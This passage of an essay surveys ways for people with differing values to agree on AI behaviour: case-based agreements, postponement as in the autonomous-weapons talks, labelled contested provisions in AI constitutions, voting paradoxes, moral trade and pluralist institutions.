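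The Russian congress treated its losers differently, making one exile organisation the party's only body abroad although the party's first congress had recognised another. Akimov, who represented the excluded body, asked whether the majority wanted unity or wanted the dissidents to admit defeat. He also proposed requiring members to accept only the programme's basic propositions, since few would agree with every line. Martov, Trotsky and Plekhanov opposed the proposal, and the congress voted it down.

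The programme still outlasted the quarrel by 14 years. One likely reason is that the party had no power to carry it out. The Mensheviks wanted local governments to own the land and the Bolsheviks wanted the nation to own it, but neither could give anyone land while the tsar ruled. A group can define its goal in detail and stay together if members won't have to act on the disputed parts for a long time, or if the losing side keeps a secure place in the group and a chance to change the decision.

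Builders of powerful AI may have none of these advantages, and people who leave a project still have to live with the AI it builds. Suppose the losing side values the winners' AI at 0.3, as before, but could start a rival project with a 40 per cent chance of shaping the future instead, and that the race between them brings a 30 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Leaving is then worth 0.7 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.41 to the losers, which is more than 0.3, so they leave. If the winners also value the losers' reading at 0.3, their expected value falls from 1 to 0.7 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.50. The winners therefore lose nearly five times the 0.11 that the losers gain. Both sides would do better with a compromise that each valued at 0.7.

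## Ways to act together while values still differ

Both sides in that example would gain from a compromise, but they need a way to reach one without first agreeing on values. People have found several ways, and each settles part of the disagreement and moves the rest elsewhere.

### Agreeing on cases and leaving the principle open

Suppose three legislators want to protect endangered species. One believes people have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and the third hopes an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without deciding whose reason is right. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory.

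In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) says that people who get stuck on an abstraction move to something more particular. He was thinking of judges, who must decide many cases quickly and go on working together, and so have good reason not to attack one another's deepest commitments. They can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that a driver called Jones broke it, without sharing a theory of punishment. Similarly, the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts relied on past practice because, as its member Stephen Breyer explained, there were good arguments on every side about which crimes deserve more punishment.

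People who share an ideal usually agree on the abstraction and disagree about cases. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that this kind of agreement is crucial to making constitutions. But people who did not make the agreement often have to decide what it means. For example, American legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and have left the agencies to work out what that requires.

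Ruth, Daniel and Ines could start from particular cases instead. All three would want their AI to call a doctor if a patient who had refused treatment asked to reconsider, Ruth because it respects the patient's choice and Daniel because it may relieve the pain. This approach works when their reasons support the same action, but the disagreement returns when they don't, as it would for the legislators over a rare beetle that has no medical use and no effect on its ecosystem.

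A court decides unfamiliar cases one at a time, and its judges can argue about each one. An AI model might handle the same kind of case thousands of times before anyone noticed, extending the agreed cases in whatever way its training happened to produce. Agreeing on cases is therefore safer if the model refers unfamiliar ones back to people.

### Postponing the question

In November 2026, the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss weapons that attack targets with little or no human oversight. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, as Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and every decision required consensus. The countries agreed to spend two years developing rules and left open whether these would be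 binding.

Some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This is deliberate ambiguity, wording chosen because each side can read it in its own way. Governments that want a treaty can say that work on one has begun, while those that don't can say they have promised nothing of the kind. Unlike the three colleagues, the diplomats in Geneva knew exactly what divided them, and they spent hours arguing over a handful of words.

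The countries agreed on a timetable and a subject for the talks. The conference president told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones countries could merely regulate. The same countries will return to the dispute over legal force, and they will still need consensus.

Postponement favours those content with the present situation. Armies can keep developing and using these weapons while the talks continue, which is why the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to the delay. But the alternative may have been no agreement at all. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers want countries to consider a process outside the convention, where no opponent could block them. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s and got a treaty in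 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Recording the disagreement in the text

A group can also write its disagreement into its rules. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose this for AI models that a country builds for its own public, with Denmark as their example. Each provision of the model's constitution would have one of three labels:

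- **Settled** provisions are those to which nobody has a material objection after deliberation. Commitments based on human rights, and hard limits on what the model may do, count as settled from the start.
- **Contested** provisions have a main version and at least one minority version of equal standing, with a note of who proposed each and why.
- **Underdetermined** provisions deliberately leave a matter to the people who later interpret the text or deploy the model. For example, a model may have to operate in countries whose laws conflict.

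A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement has survived informed deliberation, is shared by a constituency rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. Whoever asks for the label must show that all three conditions are met, so that drafters cannot use it to avoid hard decisions. The same people must write both the main version and the minority version, because a separate group might write the minority version badly. They regularly review contested provisions and can make a minority version the main one.

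Beltoft and colleagues compare the minority versions to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. The record would also show whether one constituency lost every time, which might mean that others had captured the process.

Engineers would still have to decide what the model does with a contested provision. The model could describe the range of reasonable positions, an approach known as Overton pluralism. It could follow the main version by default but let some organizations choose a minority version, or it could refer the decision to a person. If Ruth asks for advice about the reluctant patient, a range of positions may be what she needs. But a machine that controls the patient's medication has to give the drug or withhold it. Under the other two approaches, the patient's treatment would depend on which hospital chose the version or which doctor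 made the decision.

The criteria also exclude some real disagreements. People who share Ines's view of new happy beings may be scattered across every social group and so form no obvious constituency. Because provisions based on human rights count as settled, people have a reason to present their view as a matter of rights, as both sides do in the debate over euthanasia.

Beltoft and colleagues tested their process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee were developers and half were randomly chosen citizens. Some citizens were malicious and either proposed harmful provisions or flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless. When the malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95 per cent of runs passed as long as no more than 55 per cent of citizens were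 malicious. When they flooded the committee, that limit was 80 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that every developer is honest. In the simulation, an honest committee member votes for a harmful provision 15 per cent of the time and a malicious one 95 per cent of the time, and 25 votes are enough to adopt it. If 55 per cent of citizens are malicious, about 14 of the 50 committee members are malicious, and a harmful provision gets about 14 × 0.95 + 36 × 0.15 = 19 votes. If developers were malicious at the same rate, about 28 members would be malicious, and the provision would pass with about 30 votes.

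The simulation also treats every provision as either harmful or harmless, and has no separate constituencies. It therefore tests whether the process can resist sabotage, but not whether it works for people like Ruth and Daniel, who would honestly disagree about which provisions are harmful. Even with no malicious citizens, the committee granted only 82 per cent of genuine claims of disagreement. Beltoft and colleagues attribute this to the committee's limited capacity for review.

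### Voting when people have different reasons

A vote gives a definite answer, but the answer can depend on what people vote on. Suppose the three colleagues are writing a rule for cases where a user tells the AI about a plan to hurt someone. They agree that the AI should report the plan only if the harm is serious and reporting is part of the AI's role.

| | Is the harm serious? | Is reporting the AI's role? | Should the AI report? |
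|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two conditions, both pass and the AI reports the plan. If they vote on reporting itself, the proposal fails by two votes to one. Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any method that counts everyone equally, and decides each statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone, will sometimes produce inconsistent results.

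Asking more people can make the problem worse. Suppose 60 per cent of a large public accept each condition, and accepting one makes a person no more or less likely to accept the other. Both conditions win a majority, but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of people accept both. The same thing happens whenever support for each condition is between 50 and 71 per cent. A company that asks the public to approve principles one at a time could adopt a list whose consequences most people reject.

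A higher threshold would prevent this. If more than 75 per cent accept each condition, fewer than 25 per cent reject each one, so fewer than half can reject at least one of them. With five conditions, the threshold would have to be 90 per cent. Few disputed principles would pass, and the group would need a default for those that failed. If the default were not to report, Daniel would get the outcome he wants without persuading anybody.

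Voting on outcomes avoids decisions that most people oppose, but it leaves the group without a shared reason. Daniel and Ines both vote against reporting, but if the next user's plan is obviously serious, Ines will switch and the majority will vote to report. Anyone who inferred a general rule from the first vote would have been wrong. Agreements on particular cases have the same weakness.

Sunstein notes that groups whose members have different rationales are also open to strategic behaviour. If the colleagues vote on the conditions, Daniel can prevent a report by pretending to think the harm is minor. The colleagues then disagree about which questions to vote on, and whoever chooses the questions may choose the result. If the colleagues avoid that choice by putting all three majority opinions into the specification, they will give the AI contradictory instructions.

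### Trading and dividing resources

A simple vote also doesn't measure how much people care about each question. Moral trade can use differences in how much they care to everyone's advantage. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result.

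In their larger example, most people in a society want a future that common sense would recognize as a utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies humans can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, as long as neither objects to what the other does.

People with different values can also pool resources instead of dividing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone who values only bliss and someone who mainly values wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each controls half the resources and acts separately, each achieves 50 per cent of what they could with all of them. Cooperating is much better for both if each thinks the shared society is 80 per cent as good as one designed entirely by their own values, but worse if each thinks it is only 40 per cent as good.

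Trade achieves much less when each side wants as much as possible of a different thing and the two things can't be combined. Similar values can make this more likely. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because the worshippers want the same resources for worship and no act of worship serves both gods.

For a deal to work, the parties must also be able to enforce it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make enforcement much easier. The majority must not ban what the minority wants most. Timing can matter too, because a deal that would require little sacrifice today could be impossible once people are so rich that they care mainly about things they can never have enough of.

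Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good, much as a 1 per cent chance of hell outweighed a 99 per cent chance of a good outcome in Cederborg's lottery.

To allow trades but forbid threats, people would have to agree on which is which. Suppose Ines offers to leave a galaxy empty in return for payment from someone who thinks creating new beings is wrong. Ines sees this as giving up something valuable for a fair price, while the other person sees it as extortion. It would help to know whether Ines would have filled the galaxy anyway, but Ines could lie about this. They might also dispute whether Ines had any right to the galaxy. Trade lets people avoid arguing about which values are right,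 but only after they have settled who owns what and what happens if they fail to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a legal system able to prevent harmful threats might not be stable or acceptable to everyone.

### Giving up the aim of agreement

Some researchers would stop treating shared values as the goal. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. They call this assumption the axiom of rational convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

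The paper argues that people with different values live together through conventions, norms and institutions. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations share a road. The loser of a court case may obey the ruling out of respect for the process, fear of the police, self-interest or habit, while still thinking the judge was wrong. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours.

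Leibo and colleagues favour many specialized AI systems over one that behaves the same way everywhere. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant, but not from one that gives technical support. The company that makes the underlying model would keep basic safety limits, and communities could adapt the rest of its behaviour to their own norms. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over the result.

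In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also treats alignment as a question of governance. An AI system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet serve one group in ways that harm another. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides, and wants lasting institutions in which the people affected can contest the answers.

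But institutions need agreed terms too. Somebody has to write the basic safety limits and decide where one community's authority ends. The parent who wanted a science curriculum without evolution might belong to a community that approves, but the children may not want to stay in it. One reader of Leibo and colleagues' essay objected that some practices are atrocities even if a community considers them essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues accept that coexistence often depends on widely shared rules of procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these norms as practical human inventions rather than timeless truths.

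This reply is reasonable because agreeing on a court takes much less than agreeing on what is good. People can also support the court for different reasons, as the legislators did with endangered species. But the reply offers little except force for dealing with someone who rejects the court's authority. And if people obey mainly because they fear or need one another, a shift in power could end their cooperation.

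Another reader argued that coherent extrapolated volition, which offers agreement on a method, already allows for different values because it acts only where they cohere. Leibo answered that people cannot easily tell which of their values other cultures share, so any practical version would look to outsiders like an imposition. That is a good reason to distrust a small group of designers, but it doesn't show that convergence is impossible. The case for institutions holds either way, because even people who expect everyone to agree after a thousand years of reflection need courts in the meantime.

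### Permanent decisions and unequal power

All these methods work better when people can revisit a decision and nobody is strong enough to ignore the others. A very powerful AI could remove both conditions.

| Method | If the decision is irreversible | If one party holds most of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on cases | Works only if everyone accepts this particular decision | The stronger party decides the new cases |
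| Postponing the question | Fails once the decision cannot wait | The stronger party can act in the meantime |
| Recording disagreement | The minority version may never replace the main one | The record can expose domination but not stop it |
| Voting | Gives an answer, but the losers get no second vote | Works only if the stronger party accepts the result |
| Trade | Can work if the parties can enforce the deal | The weaker party has little to offer and may face threats |
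| Institutions | Work badly if they rely on correcting mistakes | May lose the ability to restrain the stronger party |

Leibo and colleagues see unchecked concentration of power as the critical danger and want overlapping institutions to prevent it. Their approach is therefore better at keeping power divided than at restraining someone who already has nearly all of it. Consensus rules protect weaker countries from decisions they oppose, but also let a strong country block limits on its own weapons.

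Trade is the approach best suited to permanent decisions, because a division of resources can last indefinitely. But the parties have most reason to make a deal before they know who will control the resources. Suppose Ruth, who needs only one galaxy, and Ines, who wants as many as possible, each have an even chance of controlling all 100, and that their value to Ines is proportional to the number she gets. Without a deal, each can expect, on average, half the value she would get by winning. If they agree in advance that Ruth will get one galaxy and Ines 99 no matter who wins, Ruth gets all she needs and Ines gets 99 per cent of the value of winning.

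But if Ines won, she could gain another galaxy by breaking the promise, and Ruth could do nothing about it. They would need an enforcement mechanism that neither could later switch off, and they would have to build it while both still had reason to fear losing.
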